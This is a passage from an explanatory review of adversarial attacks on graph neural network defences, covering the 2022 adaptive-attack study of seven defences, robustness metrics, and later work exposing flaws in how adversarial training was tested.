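Mujkanovic and colleagues, who presented their study at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, turned this experience into a procedure for graph defences:

1. Work out how the defence operates, and whether it changes the graph, the training or the network.
2. Probe for obvious weaknesses, for example with edges that broke a related model or with a search that needs no gradients.
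3. Run a gradient attack on the defended model itself. Start with a quick attack that computes one gradient, then move to projected gradient descent. For poisoning, use gradients through the training process.
4. If part of the defence blocks or distorts the gradients, adjust it, replace it with something smoother or leave it out.
5. Choose a loss that rises only when the attack gets stronger.
6. Tune the settings of the attack, such as the number of steps and their size.

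Because of step 4, the attacker may end up attacking a simplified copy of the defence. This is legitimate because the copy is only used to choose which edges to change, and the final test runs the complete defence on the altered graph. The result is therefore still a valid upper bound on robustness, though a bad simplification can make it looser. Attacks built this way lowered the measured robustness of the seven defences by about 40% on average.

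For local attacks, the gradient-free search in step 2 was often the most effective method. In each round, this greedy brute-force attack tries every edge change at the target or one of its direct neighbours, runs the defended model on each resulting graph, and keeps the most damaging change. It stops when the model misclassifies the target. For a paper with four neighbours in Cora ML, one round takes about 12,400 runs of the model. The attack uses only the model's outputs, so it needs no adaptation to a particular defence. A global version would be impractical because it would have to test every pair of nodes for each flip. However, Akhondzadeh and colleagues later made gradient-free global attacks workable with an evolutionary search.

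### Edges that pass the filter

Jaccard-GCN deletes edges between papers with too few words in common. Suppose a target paper and its two neighbours each contribute +1 to the target's margin, which is the plain average of the contributions. An attacker could try to add an edge to a dissimilar paper that contributes −4, which would lower the margin to (3 − 4)/4 = −0.25 and flip the prediction. The filter deletes that edge, so the margin stays at 1.

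Now suppose the attacker can also find papers of another class that share a few words with the target, and that each would contribute only −2. Adding one is not enough, because (3 − 2)/4 = 0.25 is still positive. Adding two flips the prediction, because (3 − 4)/5 = −0.2, and both edges pass the filter. The filter has therefore raised the number of edges the attacker needs from one to two, which protects the target from an attacker who can add only one. If the attacker can add two, a transfer attack would use both on dissimilar papers, the filter would delete them, and anyone relying on that test would wrongly conclude that the target was safe.

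Mujkanovic and colleagues needed only small changes to their attacks. Gradient attacks already avoid the edges that the filter deletes, because those edges have zero gradient. For Nettack and the brute-force search, the team removed those edges from the list of candidates. *GPromptShield* (2026) states the general principle that when a defence recognises false edges by some property, the attacker can make that property a constraint on the search.

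### What the attack should maximise

Accuracy changes only in jumps, when a node's prediction goes from right to wrong, so an attacker cannot lower it by following its gradient and instead maximises a smoother quantity. Early global attacks usually maximised the cross-entropy, the loss that models minimise in training. For one node it is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class.

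With a budget shared by all nodes, this choice can waste most of the flips. The table shows how much each of four losses rises when a node's margin $m$ changes in a two-class problem. The plain margin loss is $-m$. The Carlini–Wagner loss, named after an attack on image classifiers, is also $-m$ for correctly classified nodes but is zero for misclassified ones. The tanh margin is $\tanh(-m)$, which is steep near zero and flattens towards 1 and −1.

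| Change in margin | New error | Cross-entropy | Plain margin | Carlini–Wagner | Tanh margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to −5 | No | 1.96 | 2 | 0 | 0.005 |
| +5 to +3 | No | 0.04 | 2 | 2 | 0.005 |
| +0.2 to −0.2 | Yes | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.39 |

Only the change in the last row causes a new error. Under the plain margin, an attacker gains five times as much by making a wrong answer more wrong as by causing that new error. Cross-entropy has the same fault, and the Carlini–Wagner loss can lead an attacker to use the whole budget on confident nodes without flipping any of them. Under the tanh margin, the change that causes the new error is worth about 80 times as much as either of the others.

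Geisler and colleagues saw this waste on large graphs, where the cross-entropy often rose while accuracy stayed the same. An ideal loss would make the attack ignore nodes that are already misclassified and break the correctly classified ones in order, smallest margin first. Geisler and colleagues proved that such an attack causes as many errors as the budget allows, under the simplifying assumptions that nodes do not affect each other and that the budget needed to break a node depends only on its margin.

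The simplest way to follow this rule is to compute the cross-entropy over correctly classified nodes only. On PubMed, a citation graph of 19,717 papers, this doubled the drop in accuracy caused by a greedy attack. It hardly helped projected gradient descent. Geisler and colleagues suggest that this is because a node drops out of the loss as soon as it is misclassified, so the loss no longer favours keeping the edges that caused the error. If the edge values then add up to more than the budget, the projection shrinks them, and the node may be classified correctly again. The tanh margin avoids this because it still rises a little beyond zero, so the attack pushes each node a safe distance past the decision boundary before the gain levels off.

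For global attacks, Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore used either the tanh margin or the difference between class probabilities, which is also bounded. For local attacks they used the plain margin, because with only one target there is no other node to waste the budget on.

### Replacing an unstable step: SVD-GCN

Ordinary attacks do badly against SVD-GCN because most of the edges they add disappear in its low-rank approximation of the adjacency matrix. Taking gradients through the approximation does not solve the problem, because the derivative of a singular vector involves dividing by the gaps between singular values. Some of these gaps are tiny, which makes the gradients very unstable.

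Mujkanovic and colleagues estimated instead how much of each new edge would survive. They split the altered matrix into the clean matrix $A$ and the attacker's changes $\delta A$, and used

$$\text{LRA}(A+\delta A)\;\approx\;\text{LRA}(A)+\delta A\circ W,$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and $W_{ij}$ is the share of an edge between $i$ and $j$ that they expect the approximation to keep. The term $\text{LRA}(A)$ is now a constant, so the attacker needs gradients only for $\delta A$, and these are easy to compute.

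To find $W$, think of each row of $A$ as a point in a space with $n$ dimensions, one for every node. The approximation projects these points onto the subspace spanned by the $r$ leading eigenvectors $v_1,\dots,v_r$ of $A$. The projection matrix is

$$P=\sum_{k=1}^{r}v_kv_k^\top.$$

A new edge between $i$ and $j$ moves point $i$ by one unit along dimension $j$. After projection, the part of this movement that still lies along dimension $j$ is $P_{jj}$. The edge also moves point $j$ along dimension $i$, of which $P_{ii}$ remains. The weight is the average of the two:

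$$W_{ij}=\frac{P_{ii}+P_{jj}}{2}.$$

Suppose one paper has links to nine others, which have no other links, and the rest of the graph consists of isolated pairs. The two leading eigenvectors describe the star around the central paper. With $r=2$, $P_{ii}$ is 1 for the central paper, 1/9 for each of the nine and 0 for the rest. An edge between papers from two different pairs has a weight of 0, so the approximation should remove it. An edge from such a paper to the central one has a weight of 0.5, so the attacker should prefer it. In a real graph, too, few nodes have a large $P_{ii}$, because the values always add up to $r$. With the rank of 50 that Mujkanovic and colleagues used, they average 0.02 over the 2,485 papers of Cora ML.

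The formula assumes that the leading eigenvectors keep roughly the same direction after the attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that they do, and noted that a change along a leading direction should even strengthen that direction. The same weights work in other attacks. For Nettack, they added $\log W_{ij}$ to each candidate's score, which heavily penalises edges that would vanish. Their brute-force search skipped all edges with a weight below 0.2.

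### Thresholds and tiny numbers

GNNGuard removes an edge from a layer if the cosine similarity of its two nodes is below 0.1. An attack must treat this threshold differently from the one in Jaccard-GCN. Jaccard-GCN compares the words of two papers, which stay the same when edges change. If it deletes an edge, it will do so whatever else the attacker changes, so a gradient of zero is correct. In GNNGuard, node values after the first layer depend on the graph, so two nodes with a similarity of 0.09 may reach 0.11 once the attacker has changed another edge. If the threshold blocks the gradient, the attack cannot detect that an edge between them could become useful. Mujkanovic and colleagues placed the threshold in the calculation so that it no longer suppressed these gradients.

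Soft-Median-GDC also gives an attacker no gradient for adding a new neighbour, because it weights neighbours by their distance from the median and computes that distance only for existing neighbours. The researchers therefore computed the distance to every node in the graph during the attack. They also left out a preprocessing step that keeps only the 64 strongest links of each node.

Other obstacles are purely numerical. RGCN takes the square root of a variance plus a constant of $10^{-8}$. When the variance is near zero, the slope of the square root is about 5,000, and multiplying such numbers over many training steps ruins the gradient. Mujkanovic and colleagues raised the constant to $10^{-2}$ when they computed gradients through training, which lowers the slope to about 5. With that change, a direct gradient attack was enough for RGCN. They made a similar change to a constant in GNNGuard.

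### Meta-PGD and the attack on ProGNN

A poisoning attacker can reuse the perturbed graph from an evasion attack or compute gradients through the training process, as Metattack does. Metattack flips one edge at a time and rarely reverses a bad flip, so Mujkanovic and colleagues combined its gradient with projected gradient descent in an attack called Meta-PGD.

As in the attack of Xu and colleagues, every pair of nodes has a number $s_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, and $\tilde{A}(s)$ is the graph with these fractional flips. Each round of Meta-PGD trains a model from its starting weights on $\tilde{A}(s)$, which gives the parameters $\theta(s)$. It then works backwards through the training to find how the attack loss depends on $s$, and updates all pairs together:

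$$s\;\leftarrow\;\Pi\Big(s+\eta\,\nabla_s\,\ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta(s)}(\tilde{A}(s),X),\,y\big)\Big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection back into the budget. A pair that looked promising early can lose its value if other flips make it redundant. The final step also samples real graphs as Xu and colleagues do, but it draws 100 graphs instead of 20.

Meta-PGD was slightly more successful than Metattack overall, though not in every case. Both depend on how the models inside them are trained. Metattack was among the strongest attacks when its models were trained with plain gradient descent, but with Adam, a popular optimiser, it did worse than reusing the edges from an evasion attack. Meta-PGD can stall if it starts with all flips at zero, so starting from a graph that another attack has already altered often helps.

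Attacking ProGNN, which learns a cleaned graph together with the weights of its GNN, required several such adjustments at once. Mujkanovic and colleagues first used an evasion attack to choose which edges to change, then retrained ProGNN on the altered graph. The changes did harm only if the retraining started from the same random seed as the attacked model, and so from the same initial weights. A real attacker would not know the seed, so the researchers trained several copies of ProGNN on the clean graph with different seeds. Each step of the attack used one copy at random, so the changes had to work against all of them.

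To train so many copies in a reasonable time, Mujkanovic and colleagues left out ProGNN's slow nuclear-norm penalty and found that the attack remained as strong. They also left it out of Meta-PGD, because the penalty has no usable gradient. Meta-PGD quickly got stuck on ProGNN, so they started it from the graph it had found for an undefended GCN. When the evasion attack failed to reach a high loss, they restarted it from random points. They report that the attack needed all of these measures. The final tests used ProGNN with its penalty.

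The graphs altered to attack ProGNN served as starting points against two other defences, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC. Against GRAND, Meta-PGD found a strong attack when it started from ProGNN's altered graph, but not from the GCN's. GRAND removes features at random during training, which makes the gradient noisy, so the researchers used the same random seed in every round of the attack. To save memory, they used only one random copy of the data per training step. For Soft-Median-GDC, the poisoning attack also had to start from ProGNN's altered graph, while the GCN's was good enough for evasion.

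### The cost of an adaptive attack

The effort needed to design an attack varies widely between defences. Mujkanovic and colleagues took about half an hour to get a first working attack on Jaccard-GCN and three days for SVD-GCN. They give no figure for the other defences, because they developed those adjustments over time, but they expect others to be able to reuse the adjustments. They think anyone who proposes a defence should make a reasonable effort to break it before claiming that it works.

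Memory is a separate limit, because the full matrix that projected gradient descent works on takes about 115 gigabytes for arXiv. Geisler and colleagues avoided this by working on a random block of node pairs. After each step, their attack keeps the pairs whose values have grown and replaces the others with new random ones. Its memory use depends on the block size instead of the square of the number of nodes. On small graphs the attack was about as strong as the full version, and they used it for global attacks on a graph of 2.4 million nodes. On large graphs the block covers only a small fraction of the pairs, so the attack's strength depends more on the block size and the number of rounds. The attack also needs a defence with usable gradients, or an attacker who can repair them.

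## What the 2022 attacks on seven defences found, and why the defences failed

Mujkanovic and colleagues tested each of the seven defences against attacks computed on an undefended GCN, which was the usual practice, and against attacks designed for that defence. If the defences had been as robust as their designers reported, the two kinds of attack would have had similar effects.

### How the study was set up

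The team surveyed 49 published defences and chose one from each category they studied, preferring those with public code, except that they took two from one category, Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN, because these rest on unrelated principles. They chose all seven before running any experiment and reported the results for every one, so they could not have picked only the defences that turned out to be easy to break.

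The researchers tested each defence on Cora ML and Citeseer, randomly splitting each graph five times into 10% training, 10% validation and 80% test nodes. Every defence faced local and global attacks, before and after training. Global attackers could change up to 15% of the edges. For the local attacks, the researchers drew 120 target papers per split, 20 from each of six groups based on number of links, from papers with one link to those with 15 to 25. The attacker could make up to twice as many changes as the target had links.

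Many defences did badly with the settings their designers had published. To avoid dismissing a defence because of poor settings, the researchers looked for ones that made it more robust against their own adaptive attacks while keeping its clean accuracy constant. They tuned the GCN in the same way, which gave the defences a stronger baseline to beat.

The transfer test ran each defence on graphs that had been altered to attack a GCN with common, untuned settings. The local version used only Nettack. The global version used several attacks and kept whichever did the most damage to the GCN at each budget. Most earlier papers had used fewer attacks, so they probably overstated robustness slightly more than this test did.

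### The area above the MLP

At each budget, the researchers kept the lowest accuracy that any of their attacks had reached. They also counted attacks with smaller budgets, because an attacker does not have to use every permitted change. This gives a curve $c(b)$ of accuracy against budget that never rises. To compare whole curves after global attacks, they introduced the relative area under the curve (RAUC), which is based on

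$$\int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\,db.$$

Here $a_{\text{MLP}}$ is the accuracy of the MLP baseline and $b_0$ is the budget at which the curve falls to that level. Beyond $b_0$ the owner would do better discarding the edges, so the researchers measured the area only up to that budget. They rescaled the result so that 0 corresponds to the MLP and 1 to perfect accuracy. For local attacks they used the ordinary area under the curve, because those attacks broke nearly every target within the largest budget.

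Suppose the MLP classifies 60% of the nodes correctly. Defence A starts at 84% and loses three points for every 1% of edges changed, so it reaches 60% at a budget of 8%. Its area before rescaling is ½ × 24 × 8 = 96. Defence B starts at 76% and falls steadily to 60% at a budget of 12%, so its area is ½ × 16 × 12 = 96. The two tie, although A is more accurate at budgets below 4.8% and B is more accurate above that. Designing a model that hardly reacts to attacks therefore doesn't improve its score if the model gives up too much accuracy on the clean graph.

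Suppose someone finds a better attack on defence A, one that lowers its accuracy by five points for every 1% of edges changed. The curve then reaches 60% at a budget of 4.8%, and the area shrinks by 40%, to 57.6. At a budget of 2.5%, accuracy is 71.5% instead of 76.5%. A 40% fall in this measure can therefore mean a difference of a few points in accuracy at a small budget.

### How much robustness was left

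Across the four settings, the area under the curve was 40% lower on average under adaptive attacks than under transfer attacks. The drop was statistically significant at the 5% level in 85% of cases. Results on Citeseer were similar to those on Cora ML.

The next table gives each model's RAUC on Cora ML after global attacks, both on graphs altered to harm the GCN and on graphs altered to harm the model itself. The GCN is the tuned one, so the transfer columns come from a slightly different test than the 40% average.

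| Model | Poisoning, attack on the GCN | Poisoning, attack on the model itself | Evasion, attack on the GCN | Evasion, attack on the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| SVD-GCN | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| RGCN | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| ProGNN | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| GNNGuard | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
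| GRAND | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

Under attacks made for the GCN, all seven defences score higher than the undefended GCN, and GNNGuard has the highest score under poisoning. Under attacks made for each model, most of them lose this advantage, and GNNGuard's score under evasion drops to 0.15, well below that of the undefended GCN. The scores of the seven defences in this table fall by about 44% on average. Without SVD-GCN, the average fall is still about 36%, so the overall result does not depend on that one defence.

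SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora ML fell to 24% when the attacker changed 2.5% of the edges before training, and to 9% when the attacker changed 5% after training. The second result is worse than guessing at random among the dataset's seven classes, which would get about 14% right. SVD-GCN's accuracy fell much further than Jaccard-GCN's, although the researchers took far longer to design an attack on it, so the time it takes to design an attack is a poor guide to how robust a defence is.

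Mujkanovic and colleagues found that, with both graphs and all budgets combined, almost half of the defences did worse than the tuned GCN and most of the others did about as well as it. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some advantage in some settings, though less than their designers had reported. The clearest remaining gain in the table is Soft-Median-GDC's under evasion, 0.29 against 0.21 for the GCN. It has no such lead under poisoning.

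Making image classifiers more robust often lowers their accuracy on clean images. Among these graph models, the more accurate ones were also more robust. This is partly because of how robustness was measured, since a model that starts further above the MLP has more area under its curve. The researchers also did not rule out that more powerful defences would show a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

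A 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues produced a very different ranking, with GNNGuard the best defence on homophilic graphs. With one change per target, seven attacks made GNNGuard misclassify on average only about 5% of targets when the change was made after training, and 6% when it was made before. But the researchers left out attacks designed to get around a particular defence, on the grounds that real attackers seldom know which one they face. The 2022 figures are for attackers who know exactly how GNNGuard works.

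### Filters fitted to one attack

Several of the defences filter edges using a property observed in the changes made by a single attack, often Nettack. They fail when an attacker uses only edges that pass the filter.

The table supports this explanation. Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN and GNNGuard depend most directly on such a property, and their scores fell by 42% to 93% under attacks designed for them. The scores of the other four fell less, by 19% to 36%. Seven defences are too few to prove a rule, and ProGNN belongs only partly in the second group, since it also favours links between similar nodes.

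The altered edges also differed from defence to defence. The strongest global attacks on the GCN added edges to nodes with about two links, while those on SVD-GCN added edges to nodes with about 20, because edges to well-connected nodes survive the low-rank approximation. SVD-GCN's designers had expected the approximation to remove most of the edges that attacks in general add, as it does with Nettack's.

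The share of changes that were deletions also differed. In local attacks, it was about 2% against the GCN, 14% against GNNGuard and 17% against Soft-Median-GDC. A filter that removes false edges cannot restore real ones that the attacker has deleted. For Soft-Median-GDC, deleting genuine neighbours also makes it easier for the false ones to shift the median. Global attacks also used more deletions against these two defences than against the GCN, though deletions never exceeded 2% of the changes.

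### Attacks that were too weak

Some defences add terms to the training loss that are meant to make the model more robust. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that an attacker can cancel their effect by adding the same terms to the attack's loss. In the NeurIPS 2020 reviews of GNNGuard, one reviewer had already warned that adaptive attackers often break heuristic defences easily. The reviewer suggested a simple test, which was to add a term to Metattack's loss that rewards edges between nodes with similar representations, since GNNGuard would let those edges through. The reviewer also proposed computing Metattack's gradients on the defended model instead of an ordinary GCN.

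GNNGuard's designers replied with a version of Metattack that added the cosine similarity of two nodes to the score of the edge between them. With 20% of Cora's edges changed, GNNGuard was 71.4% accurate, compared with 65.3% for the same network without a defence. They concluded that GNNGuard could withstand adaptive attacks. The published NeurIPS meta-review names the method's reliance on homophily as the reviewers' main concern and does not mention adaptive attacks.

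Two years later, gradient attacks on GNNGuard removed its lead. The attack in the designers' reply accounted for the defence's rule but was too weak to show whether the defence worked. Its added similarity score steered the attacker towards edges that the filter would keep, but gave no estimate of how much harm those edges would do once GNNGuard had reweighted everything else. Gradients through the defended model provide that estimate.

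Even gradients through the defended model can be unreliable, as the tiny constant in RGCN and the many adjustments needed for ProGNN showed. A researcher who overlooked one of these obstacles could have wrongly concluded from a failed attack that the model was robust. None of these obstacles stops an attacker who finds a harmful graph some other way, for example by transferring it from another model.

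ProGNN also tests the claim about copied loss terms, but less directly. Mujkanovic and colleagues left the nuclear-norm penalty out of their attack, and the attack still worked. The extra terms seem to have given ProGNN little protection in the first place, so there was no large advantage for an attacker to cancel. On all eight sets of poisoned graphs that the team compared, each made for a different model, ProGNN's RAUC was within 0.03 of the GCN's.

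### The baseline and the two graphs

A defence can also look good because the model it is compared with is badly tuned. This matters for the finding that almost half of the defences did worse than the GCN. The GCN had received the same tuning as the defences, and with default settings it would probably have been easier to beat. The 40% average doesn't depend on the GCN's tuning, because it compares each defence with itself under two kinds of attack.

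Later results suggest that such choices matter a good deal. Ngo and colleagues compared attacks on models with fixed settings and on models tuned for accuracy on clean data. For one poisoning attack on one type of GNN, the share of misclassified targets differed by 15 percentage points on average. Tuning generally made models more vulnerable on Cora and Citeseer, but sometimes made them more robust on PubMed. A 15-point difference could hide or create the advantage of most defences. It remains uncertain how much of the defences' lead in the original papers came from poor baselines, because those papers also used different attacks from the 2022 study.

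Most defences have also been developed on the same two small graphs, Citeseer and Cora ML, and results differed even between these. GRAND did well on Citeseer but less well on Cora ML, where defending against local attacks was harder in general. Mujkanovic and colleagues left open whether robustness might be even worse on other graphs, though they did apply an adaptive attack to the much larger arXiv graph.

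Both citation graphs are homophilic, which suits filters that delete edges between dissimilar nodes. On Chameleon, where linked nodes often belong to different classes, Ngo and colleagues found that GNNGuard deleted every edge. No attack changed any of its predictions, so its measured robustness was perfect, but the model no longer used the graph. This would show up in the RAUC, because a model no more accurate than an MLP scores about zero however stable its predictions are.

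Undefended GNNs may be harder to attack on graphs with more links per node. Ngo and colleagues made up to five changes per target on three homophilic graphs and found that undefended GNNs misclassified only 5% to 28% of the best-connected targets. Earlier studies mostly used graphs with few links per node and chose few well-connected targets, so they may have overstated how fragile GNNs are. The budget also matters, because five changes are a small fraction of the links for a node with 50 neighbours, while the budgets in the 2022 study grew with the number of links. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the number of changes needed to break a target was usually proportional to its number of links, which is consistent with both results.

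### Transfer between defences and the unit test

The researchers also took the strongest global attack on each of the eight models, including the GCN, and applied the altered graphs to the other seven. They did this for both poisoning and evasion, which gives 16 cases. In 15 of them, no transferred attack did more damage than the one made for the model itself, though two of the 15 are ties to two decimal places. The exception was the GCN, the most studied model in the field, under poisoning. The attack made for it lowered its RAUC to 0.12, but graphs made for ProGNN lowered it to 0.10.

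The poisoned graphs made to attack ProGNN also worked very well against other models. They did more damage to each model than any other transferred attack, except for one tie. Against GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC, they were as effective as the attacks designed for those defences. Attacks transferred much less well under evasion. The best transferred attack left GNNGuard with an RAUC of 0.36, while the attack designed for GNNGuard lowered it to 0.15.

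Because some transfers succeeded, Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a unit test, which in software engineering is a quick check that a program should pass before more thorough testing. According to *GPromptShield*, the collection has about 2,700 graphs, covering both datasets, the five splits and budgets from 0% to 15%. The designer of a new defence runs it on these graphs, before or after training as appropriate, and compares its accuracy with that of the GCN. If any graph within the budget removes the defence's advantage, the designer learns, without spending days on a new attack, that the advantage does not hold in the worst case.

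Passing proves much less, as SVD-GCN shows. If it had been invented after 2022 and tested under evasion on the graphs made for the other seven models, the most damaging set would have left it with an RAUC of 0.25. The GCN scores 0.21 under the attack made for it, so SVD-GCN would have looked like a modest improvement. The attack made for SVD-GCN lowers its RAUC to 0.02. The graphs from that attack also transfer poorly to the other models, leaving each with an RAUC of about 0.5, far above the scores from any serious attack on them.

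*Resilient Graph Neural Networks* (2023) used the collection to test a new defence called CSGNN and presented the results, measured relative to the GCN, as further evidence of robustness. The results cover a more varied set of attacks than Nettack and Metattack provide. But all the graphs date from before CSGNN, so none of the attacks was designed to exploit its particular weaknesses. Designers can also tune a new defence to a fixed public collection, just as earlier designers fitted their filters to Nettack's edges. *RGDM* (2026) still describes testing on graphs altered before the defence is applied as widely adopted.

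### What the study left out

The adaptive attacks, like the transfer attacks they replaced, give only upper bounds on robustness, so the remaining gains of GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC could shrink under a better attack. In the local experiments, brute-force search usually beat projected gradient descent, which suggests that the gradient attacks missed harmful changes. The global experiments had no brute-force search to find such changes. The local poisoning attacks were also weaker than they might have been, because the researchers reused graphs from evasion attacks instead of computing gradients through training.

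The main experiments let attackers change edges but not features, and only one of the seven original papers had discussed feature attacks. The attackers also had perfect knowledge of the model and the data. Mujkanovic and colleagues acknowledge that few real attackers know so much, so transfer attacks remain relevant to security.

The seven defences do not represent all 49 either. The team excluded three methods that did not fit any category, partly because they were not primarily meant as defences. They also excluded all ten methods in the robust training category, which includes adversarial training, the approach Xu and colleagues tried in 2019. Tramèr and colleagues had also excluded this category from their study of image classifiers. The finding that defences barely improve on a GCN therefore does not cover models trained on attacked graphs.

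## Adversarial training and the flaw in how it was tested, 2019 to 2025

Adversarial training, which the 2022 study left out, is one of the few defences for image classifiers that have held up for years. Xu and colleagues reported gains from training on attacked graphs in 2019, and other groups followed. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues showed that the usual test was flawed because a model could score well by memorising the clean graph. They repeated the test without this flaw and found that adversarial training still helped, mainly when the GNN could change how much it relied on its edges.

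### Training against the current model

Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low on the worst graph within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\tilde{A}}\ \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(\tilde{A},X),y\big).$$

The inner maximum is an evasion attack and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Solving the two together exactly is impractical, so researchers alternate between them. Gosch and colleagues first train on the clean graph for ten rounds. In each later round, they run a 20-step gradient attack on the current model, then update the weights once on the altered graph. The next round discards that graph and attacks the updated model. They also attack the validation nodes in every round and keep the weights with the lowest loss on those nodes under attack.

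Jaccard-GCN filters edges by a rule fixed in advance, so an attacker could look for edges that pass. An adversarially trained model instead faces adaptive attacks throughout its training. If it learns to ignore edges between dissimilar papers, the attack in the next round shifts to other edges, and the model has to cope with those as well.

Adversarial training is still a heuristic defence. The inner attack finds a harmful graph, but not necessarily the worst one, so a low training loss does not prove that the model is robust to graphs the attack missed. The researcher also has to choose the attack budget and the permitted kinds of change before training starts.

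### A model that remembers the clean graph

Gosch and colleagues list eight earlier studies of adversarial training on graphs, all of which used the transductive setting and attacked the graph after training. The training graph therefore included every test node with its original edges.

A trivial defence can exploit this. The owner stores the training graph alongside any trained GNN. Whenever a graph comes in for classification, a preprocessing step replaces it with the stored graph before the GNN runs. The attacker's changes never reach the GNN, so its accuracy under attack equals its clean accuracy at every attack budget (Proposition 1 of the paper).

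By Proposition 2, this defence is an optimal solution to the min-max problem when the loss is the number of errors. The attacker can leave the graph unchanged, so no GNN can have a lower error under attack than the lowest error any GNN can reach on the clean graph. A GNN with this lowest clean error keeps it under attack when combined with the stored graph. It therefore solves the problem that adversarial training is meant to solve, without training on any attacked graph. The proof assumes that ordinary training finds the GNN with the lowest clean error, which real training only approximates.

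Such a defence is useless in practice. If the graph never changes for legitimate reasons, the owner can store the predictions and stop running the model. If it does change, the defence ignores genuine new citations along with the false ones and cannot classify a new paper. In the inductive setting, the test nodes arrive only after training, so neither proposition holds. The defence also fails against poisoning, because the defender never sees the clean graph.

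### How the clean answers leaked into training

The earlier studies did not store the graph on purpose, but most used self-training, which had a similar effect. In self-training, a first model learns from the labelled nodes and predicts a class, called a pseudo-label, for every unlabelled node. A second model then starts from new random weights and trains on both the true labels and the pseudo-labels.

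In the transductive setting, the unlabelled nodes include the test nodes, so the second model learns the first model's prediction for each test node on the clean graph. If training also includes attacks, the second model learns to keep that prediction when the edges change, which is what the test later measures.

To see how much this mattered, Gosch and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora in four ways: normally, with self-training, with adversarial training, and with both. The adversarial training used the same projected gradient descent attack that Xu and colleagues had used, with a budget of 10% of the edges. Most of the gain in robustness came from self-training. Adding adversarial training helped only slightly, and adversarial training alone could make the GCN less robust. They found the same pattern with other GNNs, on Citeseer and with a training budget of 5%, and concluded that most of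 the gains reported by Xu and colleagues had come from the leaked answers.

They also showed that a model can reach almost perfect robustness in this setting through training alone, without an explicit copy of the graph. They used GPRGNN, a GNN that learns how much to rely on its edges, and trained it with self-training and an attack budget equal to the number of edges in the graph. On Cora, it classified 82.0% of the test nodes correctly before any attack, and between 80.6% and 81.7% after each of four attacks that changed as many edges as the graph contained. A GCN trained in the same way lost accuracy rapidly under attack.

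GPRGNN had learned to act like an MLP, matching each node's features to the pseudo-label it was trained on for that node. An ordinary MLP is much less accurate on such graphs, but GPRGNN did well because its pseudo-labels came from a model that had used the clean edges.

### A test on unseen nodes and a GNN that can adapt

For a fair test, Gosch and colleagues removed the validation and test nodes from the training graph. On the small citation graphs, they labelled 20 nodes per class for training and 20 for validation, and set aside 10% of all nodes for testing. The remaining nodes stayed in the training graph without labels. They added the test nodes after training and only then ran the attack. Self-training is legitimate here because the pseudo-labels belong to nodes that are not used for testing.

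They also suspected that the GCN was a poor choice for adversarial training. Its formula fixes the weight of each neighbour from the numbers of links, so training can change how the model reads features but not how far it trusts the edges. GPRGNN can learn this. An MLP first turns each node's features into class scores $H$, and the model then computes

$$\text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{K}\gamma_k\,\hat{A}^k H\Big),$$

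where softmax converts scores into probabilities. The term $\hat{A}^kH$ carries scores along paths of $k$ steps, and the model learns the coefficients $\gamma_0,\dots,\gamma_K$ together with the MLP. Gosch and colleagues used $K=10$. If only $\gamma_0$ is non-zero, the model ignores the edges altogether.

Suppose a paper's own score is 0.5, its only neighbour's score is 1, and a positive final score gives the correct prediction. An attacker links the paper to a third one with a score of −2, and neither neighbour has any other links. If the model uses only $\hat{A}H$, as in one GCN layer, the paper's final score falls from 0.75 to −0.24, so the prediction becomes wrong. With $\gamma_0=\gamma_1=0.5$, the final score starts lower, at 0.63, but falls only to 0.13, so the prediction stays correct. Adversarial training can learn coefficients that make this trade-off. Gosch and colleagues call the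 result robust diffusion, because the coefficients control how information spreads, or diffuses, through the graph.

### Limiting the changes at each node

Adversarial training can produce a model that hardly uses the graph. Gosch and colleagues blame the usual budget, which limits the total number of changes but not the number at any one node. They report that on Cora ML, a 5% budget allows 798 edge changes, while the average node has 5.68 links. The 798 seems to count every edge once in each direction, because the average of 5.68 matches the version of the graph with 7,981 edges, and 5% of those is 399. Even 399 changes are about 70 times the average number of links per node.

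An attacker with such a budget can replace the whole neighbourhood of many nodes. When Gosch and colleagues attacked a GCN on Cora ML, most of the nodes they caused it to misclassify had received more changes than they had links. Earlier work by the same group on synthetic graphs found that changes on this scale usually alter a node's true class, so the model's new answer may be correct.

Their attack, LR-BCD, adds a limit for each node to PR-BCD, the attack by Geisler and colleagues that works on random blocks of node pairs. Projecting back into the budget exactly is much harder with thousands of separate limits than with a single total, so LR-BCD uses a greedy shortcut. It goes through the pairs from the highest value to the lowest and accepts each one that fits within the total budget and the budgets of both nodes. If a paper's budget is two changes and the three highest-valued pairs all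 involve that paper, the final graph includes at most two of them. Sorting the pairs is the slowest part, so the attack is about as fast as PR-BCD.

In most experiments, a node's budget was half its number of links, rounded down, so LR-BCD cannot add or remove edges for a paper with one link. Most papers in Cora ML have fewer than three links, which makes the restriction severe, although changes elsewhere can still affect a paper with one link through its neighbour. Gosch and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to find the right limit and that experts would have to set it for each application.

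The choice of limit affects what the model learns. With only a total budget, the trained GPRGNN gave most weight to $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_2$ and almost none to the odd-numbered coefficients. A two-step path can go from a node to its neighbour and back, so these terms mostly return a node's own information to it. With limits per node, the model kept using information from each node's neighbours.

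### Accuracy under attack

The table gives the percentage accuracy of several models in the inductive test, on the clean graph and under LR-BCD. The attacks were adaptive and had a budget of 25%, measured against the edges of the attacked test nodes rather than all edges in the graph. Adversarial training used LR-BCD attacks with a budget of 20%.

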